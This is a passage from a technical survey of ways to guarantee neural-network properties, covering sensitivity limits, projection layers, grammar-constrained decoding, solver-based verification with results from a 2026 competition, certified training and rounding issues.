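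Ordinary networks can exceed 99 per cent on CIFAR-10, and they passed 75 per cent on ImageNet about a decade ago. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and training data, but the loss of accuracy on ImageNet is clearly large, although it is shrinking. The best earlier 1-Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues list labelled 52.3 per cent of ImageNet correctly, and their own kept improving as they made it larger. More data also helps, though slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

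Small networks can sometimes be made more robust without losing accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two simple networks that each labelled 45 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, one with a sensitivity limit of 15.2 and the other with a limit of 7,618.8. The network with the lower limit kept more of its accuracy when they altered the pictures to cause errors.

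Sensitivity is much harder to limit in language models. They rely on attention, in which the model updates its representation of each word with a weighted average over other words, and calculates the weights from the words themselves. Because the input affects both the weights and the values they multiply, the result has no limit on its sensitivity, just as *x*² gets steeper without end as *x* grows. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that do have a limit, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the limit for one of them depends on the length of the text. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

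Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with 145 million weights on text from the internet. A model with a sensitivity limit of 10 predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the limit to 10<sup>264</sup>, which makes the guaranteed radius practically zero. A guarantee can use only a proven limit, even though the resulting model was probably far less sensitive than that. Its internal values stayed below about 160 on a large batch of text, whereas those of the ordinary model reached 148,480.

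Even if a guarantee of this kind were easy to obtain, it would be of doubtful use for text. Brau and colleagues describe early work that measures changes to a text by counting edits, so a guarantee might cover any two edits. But "open the valve" and "never open the valve" are one word apart, and a good model should respond to them very differently.

### Outputs that obey a set of limits

A projection layer extends the clamp to several limits at once. It replaces the network's output with the nearest permitted one. *Pinet* (2025) writes this as

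*y* = argmin<sub>*z* ∈ *C*(*x*)</sub> |*z* − *y*<sub>raw</sub>|²,

which means the point *z* in the permitted set *C*(*x*) that is closest to the raw output. The set can depend on the input *x*.

Suppose two valves share a pipe and their openings must not add up to more than 100. If the network outputs 70 and 50, the total is 20 too high, so the layer subtracts 10 from each, giving 60 and 40.

In principle, this need not make the network less capable. If the original network could approximate any continuous function, with the added layer it can approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* reports such a theorem for a layer called HardNet, and *CAffNet* claims the same for its own layer. But a network that could represent a good answer may still fail to learn it. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*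 (2026) notes that researchers understand less well how close training gets to the best solution, particularly when the layer changes the output a lot.

The layer must also find the nearest permitted point quickly, which is easy only for sets with a simple shape. *Pinet* requires convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The area around a pillar isn't convex. If a network steers a robot straight at the pillar's centre, the nearest safe points on the left and right are equally close, and a tiny change in the output can switch the robot from one side to the other. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved limits by repeatedly replacing them with straight approximations near the current output. Its guarantee is weaker, because the output obeys the limits only to within a chosen tolerance, and only if the limits meet certain mathematical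 conditions.

Guarantees can also interfere with each other. Suppose the engineer has built the two-valve network to be monotone, and a rising sensor reading changes its raw output from 70 and 50 to 80 and 50. The projection layer keeps the total at 100 by lowering both values equally, so the valve settings change from 60 and 40 to 65 and 35. The second valve closes slightly even though the reading rose, which breaks monotonicity. The engineer would have to prove that property again for the complete network or give it up. A limit on sensitivity still holds, because projection onto a fixed convex set never increases distances.

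### Text that follows a grammar

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a program called a decoder picks one. In grammar-constrained decoding, the decoder first removes every token that would break the grammar's rules and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 100 and each token is a digit. After "7", the model may write any digit or stop. After "10", it may write only "0" or stop, and after "100" it must stop. The text so far is always the beginning of some permitted answer. This invariant holds before the first token and every step preserves it, so the finished text follows the grammar whatever the model's weights are, unless a length limit cuts it off. Software companies use this method widely because programs that read a model's output usually need it in a strict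 format such as JSON, a common notation for data.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions this cannot make answers worse. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without constraints, and *Z<sub>t</sub>* the share of probability that remains at step *t* after the decoder has removed the forbidden tokens. With constraints, the probability becomes

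*P* / (*Z*<sub>1</sub>*Z*<sub>2</sub>…*Z<sub>T</sub>*),

which is at least *P* because no *Z<sub>t</sub>* is more than 1. For example, suppose the model writes "42", the correct answer, with probability 0.6, some other number with probability 0.1 and a sentence with probability 0.3. If the decoder forbids sentences, the probability of "42" rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same, and that the correct answer fits the grammar. It also counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong. If the sentence in the example had always been "The answer is 42", a person reading the answers would have found 90 per cent of them correct without the constraint and only 86 per cent with it. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes another way to lose a correct answer. If the grammar forbids a comma in the middle of a number, the model may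 add more digits instead and write a different number, such as 890000.

The measured size of the effect varies between experiments. Nguyen and colleagues found that constraints consistently helped when they kept the prompt and expected format fixed. The largest gain, 17.4 per cent, came from constraints that used knowledge about the answer, such as that it must have four letters. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, counted correct answers even when the format was wrong. Across six models with public weights, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared if the model reasoned freely first and put the answer into the required format afterwards.

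*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a different pattern in three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one model, roughly 4.4 in another and 25.3 in the third, Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from 2024. The effect depends on the model. Lee and colleagues found that two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better with enforced JSON than without any format. A third, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when they enforced a different format, XML. Developers can also train a model to work with its grammar, which raised accuracy by 9.8 points on average in *GrammarRL* (2026).

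Enforcement can also be slow. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to answer school mathematics problems with enforcement, although faster software exists. Overall, the drawbacks are small for good recent models that reason before they answer. But a correct format can hide a mistake. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may produce a "wrong answer, valid schema", which the receiving program will accept.

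### Deriving the network from the property

For each of these guarantees, researchers had to work out which structure would produce the property. Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, tries to derive the structure from the specification. The property concerns instructions made of parts. If *D* is the network's output, then for any instructions *u* and *v*,

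*D*(*uv*) = *D*(*u*) followed by *D*(*v*).

In Sargsyan's tasks, an instruction is a string of letters, each standing for a loop on a surface. On a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, *a* and *b* are loops that run in different directions. Given *aab*, the network has to produce points that trace *a* twice and then *b* once.

Sargsyan writes the specification as a type, a definition that a proof checker can work with. This kind of type lists a starting point, the basic loops and the rules for which routes count as equivalent. On the torus, *ab* and *ba* are equivalent because one route can slide into the other without leaving the surface. A fixed procedure then turns each item into part of a network:

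- The starting point becomes a constraint on where every loop begins and ends.
- Each basic loop becomes a small network that draws it.
- Each rule becomes a network that gradually deforms one route into the other.

To draw *aab*, the program runs the small networks for *a*, *a* and *b* separately and joins their lists of points. The equation holds whatever the small networks draw, because the program draws *uv* by joining the lists for *u* and *v*. Sargsyan proved this in Cubical Agda, a proof checker, by induction on the first instruction.

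A second proof shows that a network can't have this property if every part of its output depends on every part of its input. The computer-checked proof assumes, but does not prove, that attention mixes information this way. Sargsyan has not yet formalised the most complicated rule used in the experiments. An automatic compiler from types to networks is still a long-term aim, so the trusted base includes the step from the Agda definitions to the running code.

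Sargsyan compared these networks with transformers and other designs, training them all on instructions of one or two letters and testing them on up to ten. On the torus, the average error per loop at ten letters was 0.77 to 0.80 for the derived networks and 1.54 to 2.09 for the others, some of which had over three times as many weights. The gap was wider on two circles that touch at a point, where the order of the letters matters. The derived network drew every loop on the correct circle, while the transformer did so 14 per cent of the time. On a Klein bottle, where going around *b* reverses the direction of *a*, adding the network for this rule cut the error from 1.52 to 0.82 on instructions that involved the rule.

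These tasks are very narrow, with three surfaces and two basic loops on each, and the networks have fewer than 600,000 weights. The derived networks also start with a large advantage, because they contain the rule for combining loops, while the others have to learn it from very short examples. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the individual loops are accurate, and on the torus they still had substantial errors.

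Language mostly doesn't follow such a rule. The meaning of "bank" depends on whether the next words are "of the river" or "of England", so a model that processed each word separately and joined the results would perform poorly. Attention is useful because it lets the processing of each word depend on other words, which is also why it fails here. Sargsyan accepts that applying the method to natural language would first require a suitable formal description of how language combines its parts.

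### Can these guarantees extend to general language models?

All these properties are about numbers or symbols. An engineer can check that an output is below 100, that it rises with an input, or that a bracket is closed without knowing what the numbers or symbols stand for. The chip rules for layout and timing were similar.

Bounded outputs and grammars already work with general language models. Limits on sensitivity still reduce accuracy far too much, judging by the results of Newhouse and colleagues. Monotonicity has no obvious use for free text, because prompts have no natural order from lower to higher.

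The rule "Never help anyone make a poison" is different because whether a model obeys it depends on what its text means. Nguyen and colleagues suggest filtering out prohibited words with constrained decoding, and report a preliminary test. But a model can describe how to make a poison without using any particular word. Nobody has a program that reliably recognises harmful instructions, and a better architecture would not supply one. If such a program existed, a final layer could use it to block those instructions whatever the weights were, much like the judge that Melo and colleagues propose.

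Grammars can do more when a model acts by issuing commands. Suppose a language model manages the pipes in a factory, and its grammar contains commands to read sensors and close valves but none to open them. If these commands are its only connection to the factory, the model can't open a valve, no matter how it was trained or what an attacker writes in its prompt. Linux limits eBPF programs in a similar way. But a model that sometimes has to open valves needs that command too, and whether it is safe to use depends on the pressure. The grammar contains no information about the pressure, so the engineer also needs a shield, a separate checker that can read the sensors and block the command.

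## Can a solver check a trained network?

When an architecture does not guarantee a property, an engineer can train the network and then have a solver check the finished weights for that property. This often works. In the field's main competition in 2026, the best solver settled 94 per cent of 3,618 questions about trained networks. But many of those questions were only about whether a network's answer stays the same when a single picture is slightly altered, not whether the answer is right.

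Each question consists of a network *f*, a region *X* of possible inputs and a property *ψ*. The solver has to decide whether *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*. For the valve controller, *X* would be every combination of readings the three sensors can give, and *ψ* would be that the output is between 0 and 100. A counterexample is an input in *X* whose output violates *ψ*.

### Intervals, lines and cases

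Suppose a network has two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and computes

*y* = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) + max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>).

The engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.

The simplest method pushes ranges through the network one operation at a time. Like static timing analysis, it is quick but pessimistic. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and the difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, which gives *y* ≤ 4. This interval bound is correct but too weak. The sum reaches 2 only if both inputs are 1, which makes the difference 0, but the method ignores that the two values depend on the same inputs.

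A linear relaxation keeps a formula in terms of the inputs. A ReLU's graph has a bend in it, so the solver draws a straight line above the graph. If *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, then

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, the right-hand side is *z*/2 + 1. Using this for both ReLUs gives

*y* ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1 + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1 = *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2 ≤ 3.

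This is better because *x*<sub>2</sub> cancels out. In a deeper network, the solver also needs lines below the graph, and it carries the formulas from layer to layer.

To get down to 2, the solver has to consider cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the solver fixes which, the network is linear:

- If both pass their inputs on, *y* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 2.
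- If only the first does, *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 2.
- If only the second does, *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 2.
- If neither does, *y* = 0.

Branch and bound combines splitting into cases with bounding by lines. The solver splits on one ReLU, computes bounds for each half and splits again only where the bounds are too weak. If *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the line for the second gives *y* ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so that half is finished. The other half needs a second split, giving three cases in total instead of four.

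With *n* undecided ReLUs there may be 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for *n* = 50. But a ReLU is undecided only if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.5 and 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is between −0.25 and 0.25, both ReLUs always pass their inputs on and the solver doesn't have to split into cases. Small regions are therefore much easier to check than large ones.

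### Hard in the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but a method that always finds one quickly would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The unit max(0, *b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 when *b* is 1 and *a* and *c* are 0, the only choice that breaks this clause, and it outputs 0 for every other choice of 0s and 1s. For each input *x*, the network also computes *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is 0 only when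 *x* is 0 or 1. The sum of all these numbers can reach 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a solver that can tell whether the sum is always positive can also solve the puzzle.

The difficulty of checking a network also depends on its number of inputs. Suppose the valve controller has three inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches on at a flat plane in the space of sensor readings, and 100 planes can cut that space into at most 166,751 pieces, far fewer than 2<sup>100</sup>. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general count. With *d* inputs, *ℓ* layers and at most *n* units in each hidden layer, the number of pieces grows no faster than *n*<sup>(*ℓ*−1)*d*</sup>. This bound is useful for three sensors but not for a small colour picture, which has 3,072 inputs. The paper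 also proves that estimating a network's largest output within a constant factor is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption, no method can keep the power of *n* in its running time fixed as the number of inputs grows.

Froese and colleagues also proved the stronger result that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant *c* above 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis, Anthropic in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Going through the pieces may still be the best method, but the argument for it no longer works. The NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis, and whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions is still open.

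No verifier seems to have gained anything from the refutation so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a formula has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold after several improvements is about 2<sup>420</sup> clauses, compared with roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the formula would need about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables.

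The result also doesn't carry over automatically to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the result helps with problems that can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. For some problems about connected networks of points, the natural translation needs about *n* log *n* variables instead of *n*, which cancels the gain. Translating a neural network would probably take even more variables, because the translation has to represent the arithmetic on every weight.

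Worst-case results are weak evidence about the networks engineers want to check. Equivalence checking of chips is also hard in the worst case, but Intel's engineers could run it on whole designs because the matched flip-flops divided each design into manageable pieces. Networks have no such structure, and small random changes to their weights do not remove the difficulty, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026). The best evidence of what solvers can do is therefore their performance on trained networks.

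### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared solvers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven the year before. The organisers ran the 2026 tools on rented computers of equal cost, with 553 networks and a time limit for each question. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and scored nothing if it gave no answer.

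α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in both years. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2026 it proved 2,073 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,336. It gave one wrong answer and left the remaining 208 questions unanswered. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool, came a close second.

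The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Inputs | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
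| Picture classifiers, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Picture classifiers, 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a large picture classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall success rate is a poor guide to how solvers would do on a new network. Almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers. On the other hand, the people who set the questions about pictures and transformers left out any that a basic method could answer easily, so the failure rates there are higher than a random selection would give.

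The aircraft networks, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft, show progress more clearly because researchers have used them since 2017. The first solver took between seconds and days per question and never finished some. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds.

### Wrong answers

The organisers marked 1,135 answers in the main part of the competition as wrong. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 and nnenum had 58. The published totals do not separate false proofs from counterexamples that were missing or failed when the organisers ran them. False proofs are more serious because they could let a dangerous network into use, while a bad counterexample wastes an engineer's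 time.

False proofs are also hard to detect. A tool gets points for a reported proof unless someone finds a working counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tries many inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, and its developer acknowledges that its "proofs" are unsound. On networks that generate pictures of vehicles, it gave two wrong answers but earned points for a property that no other tool could prove.

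The same problem affects the most surprising result of the competition. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, in about a second each. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. But the benchmark's creators had removed nearly every question for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" could have got the same score as ACT. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The safer figure is 123 until someone confirms ACT's proofs.

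Two benchmarks test the solvers themselves. The first uses 100 logic puzzles with known answers, turned into networks much as described above. Four tools solved all of them, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, got 14 wrong. The second contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. Vibecheck found 39 of these without a mistake. α,β-CROWN found 45 but made its only error here. NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight wrong answers.

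Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that the solver itself would not have to be trusted. Necula and Lee used the same arrangement for kernel extensions.

### Why the number of weights is misleading

In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for VGG16 but only three-fifths of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights. This does not mean that VGG16 is easier to verify in general.

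The questions about VGG16 range from changing one pixel to changing the whole picture. If only one pixel can change, most of the network's units receive almost the same input as before, so few are undecided. α,β-CROWN answered most of the questions in 9 to 26 seconds, but the last three took around 18 minutes each on the same network. The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights, but they have only two inputs, and many of the weights are zero.

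For the transformers, each question allows every number in the picture to change at once, by up to 1/255 of its range. Attention also makes the bounds looser. It turns scores into weights with a function called softmax:

*w<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + *e*<sup>*s<sub>k</sub>*</sup>).

If there are two scores, each between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. The two weights add up to 1, but an interval method that handles them separately has to allow for both being 0.12 or both being 0.88. If the network uses them to average two values that are both 10, the answer is always 10, but the interval method can only show that it is between 2.4 and 17.6. In a real transformer, the values also vary with the input, so the solver needs bounds on the products of weights and values. These vision transformers have only two or three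 layers and label about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. The competition had no questions about models that write text.

Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in difficulty. Suppose a unit's input *z* is always between 1 and 3, so its ReLU always passes it on. The network could replace max(0, *z*) with

max(0, *z* − 2) − max(0, 2 − *z*) + 2,

which also equals *z*. But now there are two undecided ReLUs where there were none. A program called Relusplitter makes changes of this kind to produce harder test questions. Of 120 such questions and their originals, the two best tools answered all and the weakest serious competitor, n2v, answered 33. Training doesn't set out to make networks difficult in this way, but it has no reason to avoid it either.

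More computers help somewhat because they can work on different cases at the same time. But if every undecided unit doubles the number of cases, 1,000 computers can handle only about ten more units than one computer in the same time. Better bounds usually help more because they can rule out whole groups of cases.

Some tools give only a statistical guarantee, like the one from testing the valve. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that runs a large network on a sample of inputs and derives bounds that hold with a stated probability. This mode can analyse networks that segment chest X-rays, which exact methods cannot do. An earlier version of the tool, NNV, used the same approach in the competition, so some of the properties it reported as proved may have only a statistical guarantee.

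### Training networks that are easy to check

Chip designers restricted their designs so that tools could check them, and certified training tries to restrict a network's weights in a similar way. During training, a program computes bounds on the network's output for all small changes to each example, and the training adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that these bounds allow. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight.

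If training used only this worst error, the network would become very cautious and lose a lot of accuracy. One successful method, MTL-IBP, therefore mixes two kinds of error:

*E* = (1 − *α*)*E*<sub>attack</sub> + *αE*<sub>bound</sub>.

*E*<sub>attack</sub> is the error on the most harmful change that a quick search can find, and *E*<sub>bound</sub> is the worst error according to interval bounds. A larger *α* makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

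Kaulen trained six image classifiers with this method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. An image counts as certified if the network labels it correctly and the solver proves that no permitted change to the image alters the network's label.

| Pictures and largest change to each number | Network | Correct | Certified | Solver ran out of time |
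|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Accuracy is much lower than for ordinary networks, even for changes of two brightness levels. For changes of eight levels, the better network for this purpose has a certified label for only about a third of the pictures. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for networks of limited sensitivity, where the guarantee covers a total distance instead of a maximum change to each number.

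The first two rows also show how the solver can limit the number of pictures certified. The wide network labels more pictures correctly than the standard one but has fewer certified, because the solver timed out more than twice as often. If all the unfinished attempts had ended in proofs, the wide network would have had 74.6 per cent of pictures certified and the standard one 72.6. Across all six networks, the solver timed out on 2,994 pictures after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days of computing.

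Certified training only encourages weights that are easy to check, so it gives no guarantee in advance. The builder has to run the solver after training, and it may find only some of the proofs. Still, many networks are easy to check. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never splits into cases. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, including 149 of 150 about malware detection.

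Restricting a network's structure can give more certainty. Froese and colleagues show that one measure of sensitivity, which is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks in general, can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks. In these networks, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so the output can curve upwards as the inputs change but never downwards. They form a design subspace in which every network is easy to check for this property, but it excludes many functions a designer may need.

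### Proofs about real numbers

Most solvers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven decimal digits. Suppose part of a network computes

(*x* + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be false of the running program, because computers round numbers. Suppose a program adds 16,777,216 to *x* and then subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, the result is always *x*. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent 16,777,217, so if *x* is 1, the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216 and returns 0. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it returns 1. Different processors and software libraries may add numbers in different orders, so a network could meet its specification on one machine and violate it on another.

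Weights this large are unusual, and rounding errors are normally tiny. But even a tiny error can matter if a network's output is very close to the limit in the specification, and someone could choose such weights to hide a fault from a solver.

The solver's own calculations round too. When trying to prove that a value stays below 2, it might compute an upper bound of 1.9999999 when the exact bound is 2.0000001, and wrongly report a proof. To prevent this, it can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say that their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. The bounds also have to allow for rounding in the network being checked.

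The competition's organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it broke the rules of the question by no more than a small tolerance, so they could accept one tool's refutation of a property that another tool had correctly proved. In 2026 they required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and ran each one with the same fixed version of the software. A tool still got its points if the output missed the required value by at most 0.0001, but the organisers did not use such a result to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

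Companies often also round a network's weights so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Tumlin and colleagues treat each weight as a small range instead of a single number, and prove the property for every network whose weights fall within those ranges. In one test, they let the weights in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits vary by as much as 8-bit rounding would change them. They proved that the network's label stayed the same for 69 of 100 pictures, while an earlier method could prove this for only 13. They have not yet modelled the simplified arithmetic that a rounded network would use when it runs.

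The floating-point standard defines the exact result of a chip's arithmetic, including rounding. Nobody has written such a definition for the output of a whole network, and one would have to specify the order of every addition.

### Robustness and correctness

The usual property of a picture classifier, local robustness, is much weaker than the Core i7 theorem, which states the right result for each operation. Given a picture *x*<sub>0</sub> and a limit *ε*, the solver proves that

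label(*x*) = label(*x*<sub>0</sub>)

for every picture *x* in which no number differs from *x*<sub>0</sub> by more than *ε*.

Such a proof covers an enormous number of cases but only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture can move up or down by up to two brightness levels, there are up to 5<sup>3,072</sup> altered pictures, or about 10<sup>2,147</sup>. There are 256<sup>3,072</sup> possible pictures, so the robustness proof covers about one in 10<sup>5,251</sup> of them. Intel's proof for an operation on two 80-bit numbers covered only about 10<sup>48</sup> combinations, but these included every permitted input.

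The engineer also has to choose *x*<sub>0</sub>, usually from a set of test pictures, and know its correct label from another source. A certified accuracy of 66 per cent means that proofs succeeded for 66 per cent of those pictures. For new pictures, the percentage is a statistical estimate, and only if they resemble the test set. Changes in lighting or camera angle can easily exceed the limit, so some researchers describe the change they care about with another formula or network. One benchmark does this for small camera movements, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

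A complete specification for a picture classifier would have to define which arrays of numbers show a cat. Nobody can write that definition, which is why people train networks for the task. More computing power wouldn't help, because the solver would still need a property to prove.

Engineers can often write more useful specifications when a network controls or calculates something. The ten properties of the aircraft networks, for example, concern what advice the networks should give in certain situations. The solvers found counterexamples in 47 of the 186 cases. A new benchmark tests whether these networks are monotone, and the solvers found counterexamples in all 50 cases. A network with non-negative weights would have been monotone by construction.

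The power-grid questions test whether a network's plan can break physical or operating limits by more than a set amount. Another benchmark tests whether a drone controller is stable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of its questions. But this benchmark represents the drone's motion with a second neural network, which researchers trained to imitate the usual equations. The proof applies to that network's version of the drone, so the trusted base includes a learned world model.

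The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition came to language. One of them detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's creators reworded each such question and used a language model to convert each rewording into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The solver then had to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing these points. It succeeded for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be harmless. The solver also doesn't check the language model that converts sentences into points, so a new wording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

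## Can a learned model be rewritten as a program that can be proved correct?

A learned model can be rewritten as a provably correct program if the network is small and the task is simple. Researchers have trained networks to play a ball game, add binary numbers or answer questions about family trees, turned them into decision trees, programs or formulas, and proved the results correct. Nobody has come close to doing this for a whole language model. The largest verified example involves a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the proof covers only how an altered version of that model chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

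Suppose an engineer trains a network *N* to control the valve and finds that a short program *P* does much the same: "If the pressure is above 5 bar, open the valve to 80 per cent. Otherwise, open it to 20 per cent." The engineer could try to prove two different things:

- *P* meets the specification for every input *x*.
- *P*(*x*) = *N*(*x*) for every input *x*.

If the engineer installs the program and discards the network, only the first proof matters, because the network was just a way of finding the program. If the network stays in use, the engineer needs both proofs. The second is usually harder because it has to account for the network's weights. A program that agrees with the network on 99.9 per cent of inputs may be a fine replacement, but a proof about the program doesn't cover what the network does on the other 0.1 per cent.

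### Replacing the network

An early example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) turned game-playing networks into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. Their method, VIPER, records what the network does as it plays and trains a tree to imitate it. When the tree plays, its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached, so VIPER runs the network on those too, adds the network's actions to the training data and trains a new tree. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would lose more reward. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played as well as the networks.

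One of the games was a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball off the floor. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the player never loses. The solver found a case where the tree missed the ball, and they fixed this by making the game's paddle slightly longer rather than changing the tree. For the original Atari Pong, they had no equations for the ball's motion, so they could only prove that small changes to the input did not alter the tree's action.

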